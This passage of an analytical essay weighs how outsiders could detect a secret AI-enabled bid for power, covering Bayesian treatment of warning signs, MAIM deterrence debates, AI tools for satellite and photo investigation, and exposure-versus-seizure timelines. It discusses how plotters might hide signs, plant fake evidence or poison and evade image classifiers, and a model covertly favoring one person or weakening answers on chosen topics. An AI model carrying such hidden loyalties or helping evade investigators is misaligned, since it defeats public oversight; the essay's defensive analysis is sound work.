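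Real signs often share a cause. Suppose one innocent company in 20 launches a hit product each year, and the launch produces each sign 80% of the time, as often as a plot does. At the other innocent companies, each sign appears only 6.3% of the time, so each sign's overall false alarm rate is still 10%. But all three signs appear together at 2.6% of innocent companies, rather than the 0.1% expected if the signs were independent. The three signs together are therefore only about 20 times as likely at a company with a plot as at an innocent one, and the probability of a plot is about 2%.

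Collecting more signs of the same kind wouldn't help. Their joint likelihood ratio could never exceed 20, because one innocent company in 20 has a product that explains all of them as well as a plot would.

The prior matters just as much, and nobody knows it, since there are no known cases to count.

| Prior | One sign (ratio 8) | Three independent signs (512) | Three signs with a shared cause (20) |
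|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.5% | 84% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 34% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 4.9% | 0.2% |

Two careful people who agree about every sign could still reach very different conclusions if one of them thought plots more common to begin with. The invented ratio of 8 is also generous. At the current accuracy of capacity estimates, the ratio for a compute balance was a little over 3 when a fifth was diverted. Three independent signs that weak would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to less than 3%.

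### Why growth sets off false alarms

Rising demand makes AI companies build data centers, order chips, hire staff and tighten usage limits in the same year. Rising demand is therefore a shared cause of most of the signs outsiders can measure.

Faster growth across the industry also makes old thresholds much less informative. Suppose outsiders flag any company whose computing capacity grows faster than it did at nine in ten innocent companies last year. If growth rates follow a bell curve and the whole industry speeds up by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 39% of innocent companies, up from 10%, and 97% of plotters, up from 80%. A plotter is then only about 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent company, down from 8 times. An alarm set at $10 billion of unexplained computing costs would have become outdated in a similar way. That sum exceeded Anthropic's entire computing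 bill in 2025 but was about 1% of its commitments by autumn 2026.

Watching more companies also adds false alarms. In the invented example, someone watching 50 companies would see any given sign at about five innocent ones every year, and all three signs together at one or two. A real plot would occur about once in 20 years.

Outsiders can compare a company with its current competitors instead of with its own figures from last year, which removes the effect of industry-wide growth. But there are only a handful of leading AI companies, and they differ so much that one will nearly always look unusual.

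### Combinations that a boom does not explain

Signs are stronger evidence together if the usual innocent cause of one would make the others less likely. New data centers should normally give customers faster service, so if a company's capacity rises while its service gets worse, the combination needs a further explanation. The table shows plausible patterns for four situations, though nobody has measured how often they occur.

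| Situation | Capacity | Customer service | Users and revenue | New public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expansion | Up | Same or better | Up | Possibly |
| Hit product | Up, after a delay | Slower | Up sharply | Already released |
| Large training run | Same or up | Slower | Little change | Usually, months later |
| Diversion to a secret project | Same or up | Slower | Flat or down | None from the project |

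Revenue is the most useful addition, because outsiders could use it to tell a diversion from a hit product. In the invented example, if they could rule out a hit product, the joint ratio of the same three signs would rise from 20 to about 2,000, and their estimate of the probability of a plot would rise from 2% to 67%. This assumes that plotters launch hit products as often as anyone else, and that the signs have no other innocent cause in common.

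A large training run is one such cause, and outsiders can distinguish it from a diversion of compute only by waiting to see whether a new model is released. Even if none is, that proves little, because companies now often have safety or commercial reasons to withhold one.

Purchases that fit no stated product can also be informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking whether a company's claimed activities make sense given its goals. Its example is a major AI company that says it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. The paper also suggests checking whether the company's cash flows add up. It treats both checks, along with satellite images and open-source intelligence, only as supplements to stronger methods, because each is too narrow or a determined violator could evade it.

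The absence of a sign is also evidence against a plot, but it is weak evidence unless most plots would produce that sign. If a sign appears in 80% of plots and 10% of innocent cases, not finding it cuts the odds of a plot to less than a quarter of what they were. If the sign appeared in only 20% of plots, not finding it would cut the odds by about a tenth.

The share of hidden sites that outsiders detect may be low and falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a plotter who combines many separate clusters of 5,000 chips each, and cites an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, computing that needs ten megawatts today would need about one megawatt in five years, and could run with the same cooling equipment as a hotel.

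### From spare capacity to a bid for power

Outsiders who find chips they can't account for might conclude that a company has unexplained capacity, that it is running a secret project, or that the project aims at illegitimate power. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Unexplained computing capacity is common because many counted chips have no known owner or location. Secret projects are also common, since most companies don't disclose unreleased products.

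Suppose outsiders are 90% sure that a company has unexplained computing capacity. If a fifth of such companies use it for a secret project, and one secret project in 100 aims at illegitimate power, the probability of a plot is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.2%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that outsiders can be nearly certain the capacity exists and still know little about its purpose.

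Better satellite images could raise the 90% to 99% and would still leave the probability at about 0.2%. To learn about the purpose, outsiders have to look at people and institutions:

- **Who doesn't know.** Any company hides projects from rivals. Hiding one from its own directors, auditors or regulators, or lying to them about it, is much harder to explain commercially.
- **Whom the systems obey.** A released model that repeatedly favors one person, and does so only under narrow conditions, would be fairly direct evidence, although training can also produce such a bias by accident.
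- **What the project connects to.** Weapons production, access to military command systems or control over election records would matter far more than another thousand chips.
- **Who loses the power to object.** A leader may dismiss inspectors, replace directors or move decisions to a smaller committee. Each step can be lawful, so the timing and the people who benefit matter most.

Customers can test a model's behavior, but most of the other evidence is hard to find without an insider or appears only when the group is already using its advantage to take control. Baker and colleagues warn that a forbidden use of AI might have no visible economic, scientific or military effects before it does harm, especially if the developer uses the system only internally. Even if outsiders did see a sudden advance, it might have an ordinary cause.

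Refusing to answer questions can also be a sign. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a state has broken the rules if it won't cooperate. This works because the state agreed to cooperate. But a company that owes a journalist no explanation may refuse just because it wants to protect its trade secrets.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) applies a similar argument to states. It argues that if a rival protects its AI project against sabotage and rejects demands for transparency and negotiation even as pressure increases, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." This goes too far, because a state that wanted only to defend itself would also protect its data centers once others had threatened to attack them. Rejecting every offer to negotiate is better evidence, but a government that feared theft of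 its models might do that too.

### When someone fakes or hides the signs

A plotter who knows which signs outsiders are watching for will try to suppress them. Suppressing a sign three times out of four lowers its hit rate from 80% to 20% and its likelihood ratio from 8 to 2. Suppressing it seven times out of eight lowers the ratio to 1, which makes the sign worthless as evidence, even though it would still look impressive in a list.

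Some signs may be deliberate fakes. A rival firm could spread a rumor, or a plotter could arrange harmless oddities so that investigators waste time and lose credibility. Job postings and newly registered companies cost very little to fake, whereas a 100-megawatt data center costs billions of dollars. A sign that is cheap to fake therefore needs confirmation from one that is expensive to fake, or from records that the suspected faker doesn't control.

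Financial rewards create a similar problem. Baker and colleagues point out that paying whistleblowers could tempt employees to invent accusations, and suggest paying only when someone can confirm the claim independently. The same rule would suit rewards for outside investigators.

### What a false accusation costs

How much evidence is enough depends on what outsiders intend to do with it. Acting makes sense if

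odds of a plot > harm from acting against an innocent company ÷ benefit of acting against a real plot

If stopping a real plot does 100 times as much good as a false accusation does harm, an accusation is justified once the probability of a plot exceeds about 1%. The three signs with a shared cause give a probability of 2%, which is above that threshold. But about 98 of every 100 companies accused on such evidence would be innocent.

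A false accusation could do considerable harm. An innocent company might lose customers and investors, or have to reveal valuable secrets to clear its name. If investigators are wrong several times, people may ignore them when they are right, and officials have ignored even correct warnings for years. A head of state could also accuse an AI company of plotting as a pretext for taking control of its models, making the accusation part of a power grab.

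Much weaker evidence can justify asking a question than making an accusation, because a question does much less damage. Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe ways for inspectors enforcing an agreement to respond to ambiguous findings. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then concentrate more analysts, satellites or random checks on the suspicious site. Next they could ask to see normally confidential information, such as a developer's code. In extreme cases they could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation, which could be very expensive. They could also impose partial penalties, so that nobody could get away with a large violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

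Journalists can use only the mildest of these responses, such as asking questions, but they can do so repeatedly, and a false answer gives them a specific claim to disprove. Asking questions also warns a plotter, so regulators who can seize documents may prefer to do that first.

### Can states watch each other well enough?

Governments face the same calculation with far more at stake. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper acknowledges that states would have to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only serve consumers.

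Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, replied in AI Frontiers that states probably couldn't do this accurately and quickly enough. In his example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials might mistake this for a surge toward superintelligence and begin sabotage, and China might retaliate. A miss could be just as dangerous, for example if American spies overlooked a powerful new model design.

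Arnold gives four reasons for expecting such errors:

- Computing capacity, chips and data centers may be poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.
- A breakthrough could arrive faster than a rival can detect and assess it.
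- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working at once, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Espionage can itself provoke a conflict, and spies sent to monitor a project might steal its methods and speed up their own side.

States might also spread disinformation to make their progress look slower than it is. A government that suspects a rival is close must then either wait for better information or attack. The formula for acting on a suspicion implies that the more a government fears missing a real threat, the less evidence it needs to attack. A government that attacked whenever the probability of a threat reached 1% would usually attack a project that posed no such threat.

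Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that agreed inspections and gradual escalation would reduce it. This is a reasonable argument for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but in making it they largely concede Arnold's point that states may be able to see little.

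They are more optimistic about detection because leading AI projects need huge, hot data centers that their owners can't easily put underground, and because most companies' security is so lax that a capable state could obtain their internal information. They also say most projections allow months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise thinks China would probably notice an American acceleration in time, though not if it came from an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough.

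Rivals who notice progress may still not know when to act. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), MAIM assumes a level of progress that rivals can both monitor and interrupt. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear trigger for a response. Delaney adds that a country could enlarge its data centers and training runs so gradually that no single step seemed to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter, and that states can clarify them through talks and mild early sabotage.

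Delaney also estimates how likely the whole mechanism is to work. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney calls the three steps "largely independent." Independence is needed to multiply the likelihood ratios of three signs, but not to multiply these percentages, because each is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened.

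More inspection might not settle the dispute. According to War on the Rocks, every extra assurance can expose strategically valuable information, but limiting what inspectors see leaves doubts that domestic opponents of an agreement can exploit. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations but also lets them infer more about unrelated secrets, so the conflict remains.

METR's assessment of Anthropic supports Arnold's doubts about public evidence, because it depended on inside access. But a state with spies inside the company might have learned the same things, so the assessment is weaker evidence about what governments could detect than about what journalists could. Much of Hendrycks and Khoja's optimism depends on stolen information that most outsiders will never have.

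Rival states also need to establish less before they act. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no government could trust a rival to use superintelligence peacefully, so the capability itself is the threat. A foreign government that discovered a head of state's secret AI project could therefore decide to sabotage it without knowing whether the head of state planned to use it against other countries or at home.

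## Does AI make open-source investigation faster?

Journalists and independent researchers depend on public material, and there is far more of it than they can read. AI systems can go through it much faster than people can. Whether investigators reach a finding sooner as a result depends on how much of the investigation would have been spent reading.

An investigation has roughly five steps. Investigators collect images, permits, company filings and other records, then search them for the few that matter. They link those records, for example by showing that the company named on a building permit belongs to a larger one. Then they check for mistakes and innocent explanations, and publish the result where people who can act on it will see it.

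Recent tests of AI on this kind of work mostly measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of time saved. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that every significant paper uses its own private data, so nobody can compare the results. It calls for a shared benchmark that would also measure how well analysts complete their tasks with and without AI.

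### Searching satellite images

The shortage of human reviewers is most extreme in satellite imagery. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) says that commercial high-resolution satellites photographed millions of square kilometers a day, and that one analyst could review about 100 square kilometers a day. At that rate, reviewing a million square kilometers a day would take 10,000 analysts.

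Many newer tools use a model to turn each small patch of an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar places. An investigator who has found one data center can then search for the patches with the closest embeddings, without first labeling thousands of examples.

Earth Genome used this method to map livestock farms in several countries, according to its *Cows going global*. It took some known farms from open data, used similarity search to find more, and trained small classifiers on the results. It later concluded that the classifiers were probably overfitting, meaning they had learned quirks of the training examples and might do worse elsewhere. Earth Genome now offers free embeddings for the whole world, and in November 2026 it was testing a monthly search for landscape changes, according to its *Embeddings for all*. Such a search could detect newly cleared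 land.

Published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well AI tools can identify data centers. *Lens* (2026) presents a tool for searching free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites that needs no training for a particular target. Its main test divides 5,128 images into about 1.3 million patches, each 160 meters across, and checks the results against ten types of land cover. A tool could be very good at telling cropland from forest and still confuse a data center with a warehouse. *Google's AlphaEarth Foundations tracks the whole planet's climate* reports that AlphaEarth classified changes from one type of environment to another with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 72% for the next best method.

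Even an imperfect classifier can greatly reduce the area an analyst has to review, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose a region of 100,000 square kilometers, about the size of Iceland, contains 20 data centers, each filling one patch of the size used in the *Lens* test. The region has about 3.9 million patches. If the classifier finds 18 of the data centers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other patches, it produces about 410 candidates, of which 4% are real. An analyst who reviewed 100 square kilometers a day would need 1,000 days for the whole region, but the flagged patches cover about ten square kilometers.

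The classifier also saves money. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to FAS, so sharp images of the whole region would cost at least $1.5 million. Images of one square kilometer around each candidate would cost at least $6,000, although sellers often require a larger minimum order.

But the classifier can't identify what a building is for. In 2024, Stanford HAI wrote that no automatic method could establish whether a site was making nuclear weapons, because the signs are subtle, differ between facilities and are often deliberately hidden. A data center running a secret project may have no distinguishing signs on the outside.

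### Locating photographs

A passing truck driver might post a picture of an unnamed construction site, and investigators would have to work out where it was. Two benchmarks compare AI systems with expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing where Google Street View images were taken. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) used 500 scenes and scored whether the models named the right country. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models 282 tasks in an offline copy of Street View, where they could turn, zoom and move along the road.

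| Task | Best AI result | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country (Talreja and colleagues) | 91% | 90% to 97% |
| Give the coordinates, 42 championship rounds (Mao and colleagues) | About 207 km off | About 70 km off |
| Name the street, city, state or country, 80 questions (Mao and colleagues) | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Find, read or count nearby objects, 80 questions (Mao and colleagues) | 35% | Not tested |

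Mao and colleagues calculated the two distances from average game scores, using this formula:

score = 5,000 × e^(−10 × distance in km ÷ 14,917)

The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The players had one minute per round, but they could place their guesses on a map, and the human figure uses the better of two guesses. The models had up to 40 steps and no map. The gap between 70 and 207 kilometers is large for someone who has to search the surrounding area, because a circle with the larger radius covers almost nine times as much ground.

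Investigators usually need to identify a street or a building, and the models are much weaker at that than at identifying a country. The five models that were best at naming places answered 81% to 89% of the country questions correctly, but only 27% to 45% of the street questions. There were only 11 street questions, so that range represents three to five correct answers. Mao and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the newest models may do better.

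The scoring also gives zero points for an answer of "I don't know." GPT-5.2 often gave that answer, which put it near the bottom of the ranking. In a set of 80 locations, it averaged 4,324 points on those it did answer, slightly more than GPT-5.4 averaged on all 80, though it may have answered only the easier ones. An investigator with 1,000 photographs might still prefer a model that locates a few of them accurately to one that guesses every time.

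Web access did not reliably help. When Mao and colleagues let 13 models search the web, seven improved on the championship rounds but only four on the other set of locations. Gemini 3.5 Flash used its steps searching and scored zero in all 42 championship rounds.

### Right answers with invented reasons

A correct location is of limited use if nobody can check how the model found it. Talreja and colleagues collected 800 explanations from three expert players and used a language model to score how closely other explanations of the same scenes matched them. Explanations by two experts scored 57 out of 100 when compared with each other, and the best AI model's explanations scored 44 when compared with the experts'. As a baseline, explanations from a language model given the location but not the picture scored 18. Small models that anyone can download scored only slightly higher than that.

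James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech (2026) that he thinks the models recognize a place first and then look for evidence to support the answer. Some of the details they cite are in the picture and some are made up. If a journalist published a made-up detail, the suspected company could disprove it and cast doubt on a correct location.

Mistakes also spread from one step to the next. *GeoAgent* (2026) found that when a model's final guess was wrong, exploring further had hardly brought it closer to the right answer, and attributed this to confirmation bias. In an experiment described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, models that got the location wrong often got the date and the photographer wrong too. If an investigation had five steps in a row and an AI system got each one right 90% of the time, it would get all five right only 59%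 of the time.

A checker should therefore start from the original photograph, without seeing the first answer. A second AI model can do this quickly, but it may have learned the same errors as the first. Columbia Journalism Review concludes that language models can supply clues but can't replace fact-checkers.

### Reading permits and linking companies

When researchers at Epoch AI can't find a data center in published satellite images, for example, they use AI tools to search for written sources, and often find a more precise address. They also use AI to find local governments' permit databases, search them for a particular site, and find statements by companies that worked on it.

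People still do much of the rest. The researchers search satellite images by hand, as they did in Madison County, and sometimes have to read permits themselves to find the detail they need. When Guidi and colleagues compiled their list of American data centers, they also examined aerial images by hand to confirm that each address belonged to a building that could plausibly be a large data center.

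With this mixture of methods, Epoch AI expanded its database from 13 sites to 99 in about a year. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026. Nobody can say how much of the database's growth is due to AI tools, because Epoch AI also extended its search to other countries and companies were building more data centers.

Epoch AI gives no error rate for its AI searches of permits. An AI system that reads documents in bulk can misread or overlook some of them. A person can catch a misreading by opening the document, but nobody opens the documents that the system has rejected. Checking a random sample of those helps. If a system rejects 10,000 permits and a person reads 300 of them at random without finding anything relevant, the investigator can be 95% confident that the system wrongly rejected fewer than about 1%, or 100 permits. The system could still easily have missed the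 permit for a single hidden site.

Linking companies has the opposite problem, too many matches. Two registers with a million companies each contain a trillion possible pairs. Even a program that wrongly matched one pair in a billion would produce about 1,000 false links. In practice, programs first narrow the comparison to similar names or addresses, but companies that share an address may be unrelated. One office building in Wilmington, Delaware, has been the legal address of more than 250,000 companies, so an investigator would still have to check whether two companies there have anything else in common.

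### Delays that faster analysis doesn't remove

Software can analyze an image in seconds, but only after a satellite has taken it. Sentinel-2 satellites pass over a given place about every five days, according to *A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping* (2025). If the sky is clear on one pass in three and the weather on each pass is independent, clear images will be 15 days apart on average, and about one month in eleven will have no clear image. Cloudy weather often persists, which makes long gaps more common. Radar satellites can see through clouds, but their images are harder to interpret.

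Outdated data causes longer delays. Guidi and colleagues used a map of building outlines from March 2024. They warn that aerial images and recorded addresses may also be out of date. New data centers may be missing from all of these sources. Permits go out of date when a company changes its plans, and some local governments don't put them online at all. Trade records can take months to reach investigators. AI can help investigators find a record sooner once an agency releases it, but it can't make the agency release it sooner.

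AI also can't read records that outsiders never receive. A utility's detailed power readings, a cloud company's usage data and the blacked-out prices in Anthropic's contracts would be more useful than a better search of public information.

Finally, somebody has to vouch for the result. In 2022, reporters didn't use a correct warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine because the radar image was too blurry. An AI system that had produced the same warning an hour earlier would have faced the same objection. An editor who risks a lawsuit over a false accusation will want to understand the evidence before publishing, which may take longer if an AI system found it in 50 databases.

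### Fake evidence and attacks on image analysis

AI also makes false evidence easier to produce. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) points out that convincing fake photographs and documents used to require an intelligence agency's support, and that anyone can now make them with widely available models. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, is concerned with people who sell invented secrets to spies, but plotters could use the same tools to send journalists false tips.

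Satellite images can be fake too. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (2026), from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, presents a benchmark for detecting manipulated images and identifying the kind of manipulation. Investigators who buy an image directly from a satellite operator are better protected than those who rely on a screenshot from an anonymous account, because a plotter would have to tamper with the operator's data to deceive them. They can also compare the image with another operator's from the same week.

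Plotters could also leave the image alone and attack the software that analyzes it. He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, takes up such threats to satellite analysis. A conference abstract on the same subject, *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, distinguishes four kinds:

- **Data poisoning** corrupts the examples from which a model learns.
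- **Model evasion** makes an object look like something else to the model.
- **Data inference** reveals what was in the training data.
- **Model extraction** copies a model by studying its answers.

The first two could hide a site directly, and the other two could tell plotters what investigators are looking for. It is less clear how well any of this would work outside a laboratory. RAND notes that early attacks slightly altered every pixel of an image, which is impractical against a real sensor because an adversary is unlikely to have access to it.

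A building disguised well enough to fool a classifier may still be obvious to a person, but nobody may look at it, because investigators use classifiers so that they only have to check what gets flagged. They could reduce this risk by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged places, as with rejected permits, although the sample is unlikely to include any particular building.

### Does this make human sources more important?

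Mulligan's article appeared in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, in March 2026, and gives his own views, not the agency's. He argues that AI will make human sources more valuable, for three reasons.

The first is that technical collection is becoming cheap. Anyone can now order satellite images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters, so they give an intelligence service little advantage over its rivals. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses. Statistical models once made a few gamblers rich, but after every serious gambler had them, the remaining advantage came from human judgment. In his view, spies will likewise gain an advantage from what only people can tell them, such as a foreign leader's intentions.

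This reasoning applies only partly to exposing a plot. Intelligence services compete to know what others don't, whereas journalists want as many people as possible to confirm a finding. If 50 groups can photograph the same suspicious site, none has an advantage over the others, but the plotters are more likely to be exposed. Mulligan's point about intentions still applies, because images rarely show what a project is for.

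The second reason is noise. Mulligan imagines a country that generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one of intelligence value. If an eavesdropper can't tell them apart, any given call has only a one-in-eleven chance of being real. A human source could know which calls were real, even without knowing what was said. A plotter could similarly hide real job postings or company registrations among fake ones.

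The third reason is that people may no longer be able to trust electronic messages. AI can already imitate a person's voice or face, and Mulligan thinks it may also weaken encryption. Spies have long passed information without electronics, for example by leaving it in an agreed place for someone to collect. An employee who wanted to reach a journalist could do the same.

The article mainly covers what intelligence officers should do and makes few claims about what is already happening. It also describes how human sources can use AI to invent reports, and how automated surveillance makes it harder for them to meet anyone in secret. A company could watch its own employees with similar tools. AI may therefore make a leak more valuable, but also more dangerous for the leaker. If nobody takes that risk, outsiders have to deal with the noise by relying on traces that are hard to fake, such as large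 buildings.

### Who controls the investigators' tools

Many of the best tools belong to companies that outsiders might need to investigate. Google, for example, makes AlphaEarth, Google Earth and Street View, but also develops leading AI models and builds data centers for them. Investigators who rent access to a model depend on its developer to keep offering it.

The investigative group Bellingcat experienced this in the summer of 2025. It had tested how well AI models could locate its staff's holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first. Two months later, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, it repeated the test with 20 photographs and 24 models. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5, which did considerably worse. One version of GPT-5 named the wrong country for a city street that o4-mini-high had identified correctly.

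OpenAI had also withdrawn the older models. After complaints it restored one, GPT-4o, but not those that had done best in Bellingcat's test. The new winner, Google's AI Mode, was available only in India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The episode shows that investigators depend on AI companies, but nothing in it suggests that OpenAI meant to hinder them.

A company could limit an investigation less visibly by having its model give weaker answers on a chosen subject. Anthropic has done this for some requests about AI development without telling the users affected. A company could also observe an investigation, because a model running on its computers receives whatever the user sends. A journalist who uploads permits and photographs of a secret site to a model run by the site's owner sends the owner that evidence. The company may promise not to look, but the journalist can't verify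 that. The danger that a company would use these powers against an investigation of itself is inferred from what it could do. Neither Bellingcat's experience nor Anthropic's restriction is an example of it.

Investigators can protect themselves by using a model from a rival company, which has no obvious reason to shield the suspect. That would help less if the plotters were in a government with power over several AI companies. Rivals might also have good reasons to impose the same restriction. A model that can work out where a photograph was taken can help a stalker find someone, and a developer that blocked such requests to protect privacy would block investigators too.

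A model that investigators run on their own computers avoids both problems, since its developer can't withdraw it or read the requests. *Learning to Wander* (2026) finds that the gap between open and closed models in locating photographs is narrowing. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open-source AI geolocation to near-parity with top commercial models* describes an open model from Tencent and several Chinese universities that aims to match Gemini 2.5 Flash. GeoVista relies partly on live web searches, so a search company could still see some of what the investigator is looking for.

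The gap is wider on harder tests. On the championship rounds, the open model Qwen3.5-397B had an average score equivalent to an error of 1,210 kilometers, compared with 207 for Claude Opus 4.8. Mao and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to unanswered questions. Investigators who want privacy may therefore have to accept a weaker model, while plotters inside an AI company could be using a model that outsiders can't use.

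## Can faster exposure keep up with a faster seizure of power?

Investigators may still expose a plot in time even if the plotters have a better AI model, because both sides have some work that no model can speed up. Journalists may have to wait for a satellite to pass over a site, and plotters may have to wait for a factory to open or a court to rule.

### Comparing the two times

The race can be described with two sums:

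exposure time = wait for a trace + analysis + verification and response

conversion time = software work + physical and institutional work

Exposure time includes the time it takes to respond, because proof of a plot is of little use once nobody can stop it. A leak could skip the wait and most of the analysis, but it is a separate route to exposure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that plotters need 18 months to seize power. A trace appears after four months, investigators take five months to analyze it, and verification and response take another three. Outsiders would then stop the plot after 12 months, six months before it would have succeeded.

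If AI makes analysis ten times faster, the five months become half a month and exposure takes 7.5 months. If AI also makes everything the plotters do three times faster, they finish in six months and win. No further improvement in analysis could help the outsiders, because waiting, verification and response alone take seven months.

But suppose that six of the plotters' 18 months are physical work that AI can't shorten, such as building drones. If software work becomes ten times faster, the other 12 months shrink to 1.2, and conversion takes 7.2 months. The plotters still finish first, but only by about nine days.

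A nine-day lead means little when the times are uncertain. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that each total has an 80% chance of being within a factor of two of the true value, and that the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| What AI speeds up | Exposure | Conversion | Chance that outsiders are first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 18 months | 70% |
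| Analysis, tenfold | 7.5 months | 18 months | 87% |
| Analysis tenfold, all conversion threefold | 7.5 months | 6 months | 39% |
| Analysis and software work tenfold, with 6 months of physical work | 7.5 months | 7.2 months | 48% |
| Analysis and all conversion tenfold | 7.5 months | 1.8 months | 3% |

As AI gets faster, the result depends increasingly on the steps it can't speed up. In the near tie, these steps take the outsiders seven months and the plotters six. Making analysis a hundred times faster instead of ten would save the outsiders only another two weeks, while cutting verification and response from three months to two would save them a month.

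The example also assumes that the trace appears after four months however fast the plotters work. That may be wrong if the first trace is the physical work. Suppose outsiders see nothing until the plotters start building drones, after 1.2 months of software work, and notice the construction at once. Exposure then takes 1.2 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.7 months, and the outsiders win by 2.5 months. Faster software work wouldn't help the plotters, because it would bring the visible construction forward by the same amount. But the outsiders would still need the faster analysis, because with the original five months of analysis, exposure would take 9.2 months and the plotters would win.

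Nobody can yet replace the invented numbers with measured ones. The historical exposures that clearly needed no leak took between five days and about 16 months. No AI-enabled conversion has happened, so there is no record of how long one takes. Tests of AI in open-source investigation mostly measure accuracy rather than speed, so the tenfold speedup in analysis is also a guess.

### A model of secret nuclear programs

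The closest published model of such a race is about nuclear weapons. In a September 2025 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Allison and Herzog considered whether AI might help states hide weapons programs faster than it helps others find them. Their Relative Advantage Index is the difference between two abstract scores:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) measures how much technologies such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software help a state build a weapon secretly in year t. D(t) measures the ability to detect such a program with tools such as satellites and the analysis of trade data. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50, so the index, P − D, starts at −30, which favors detection. A positive index would favor the secret program.

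They expect concealment to improve smoothly because companies keep making general-purpose AI better for commercial reasons, whether or not anybody wants a bomb. In the model, P grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off below 120, because a weapons program still needs materials and equipment:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate g is 0.23 a year in the "Limited AI" scenario (an initial doubling time of about 36 months), 0.33 in "Disruptive AI" (about 25 months) and 1.19 in "Transformative AI" (about 7 months).

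Detection improves in steps, usually after a crisis. For example, revelations about A. Q. Khan's network, which sold nuclear technology, led to new ways of combining trade and shipping records. Even a promising detection method can go unused for years while officials test it or argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets. Allison and Herzog compared two levels of investment. With ordinary investment, D rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. With a "moonshot," a large early investment, D rises by 12 points in year 1 and 10 points each in years 3 and 6.

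The index determines the chance of detecting an attempt:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

Under this formula, detection is 98% likely when its score leads by 10 points, 55% likely when the scores are equal, and 12% likely when concealment leads by 10 points. A fairly small change in the gap between the scores can therefore make nearly certain detection unlikely. The change is even steeper for the moonshot, which uses 0.6 in place of 0.4.

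Allison and Herzog estimate that states begin secret attempts at an average rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. They based this on about ten technologically advanced states, each with a 0.5% chance of starting a program in a given year. They checked it against the programs discovered since 1991, which give a rate of 0.06 a year if those that began before 1991 are excluded. The check can't include programs nobody found.

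In some simulations, states attempt a program more often when they have a good chance of escaping detection. The rate of attempts is 2.5 times the original when concealment leads by 40 points, and approaches four times the original at larger leads. The table shows the probability of at least one undetected program within ten years.

| Growth of concealment | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, attempts can increase | Moonshot, attempts can increase |
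|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Most of these results depend on when concealment overtakes detection. With ordinary investment, the formulas give 6.3 years for Limited AI, 4.4 years for Disruptive AI and 1.1 years for Transformative AI. The Transformative AI case leaves 8.9 years of the decade. Multiplying those 8.9 years by 0.05 attempts a year and a 90% chance of escaping detection gives 0.40 undetected programs, the same as in the simulation.

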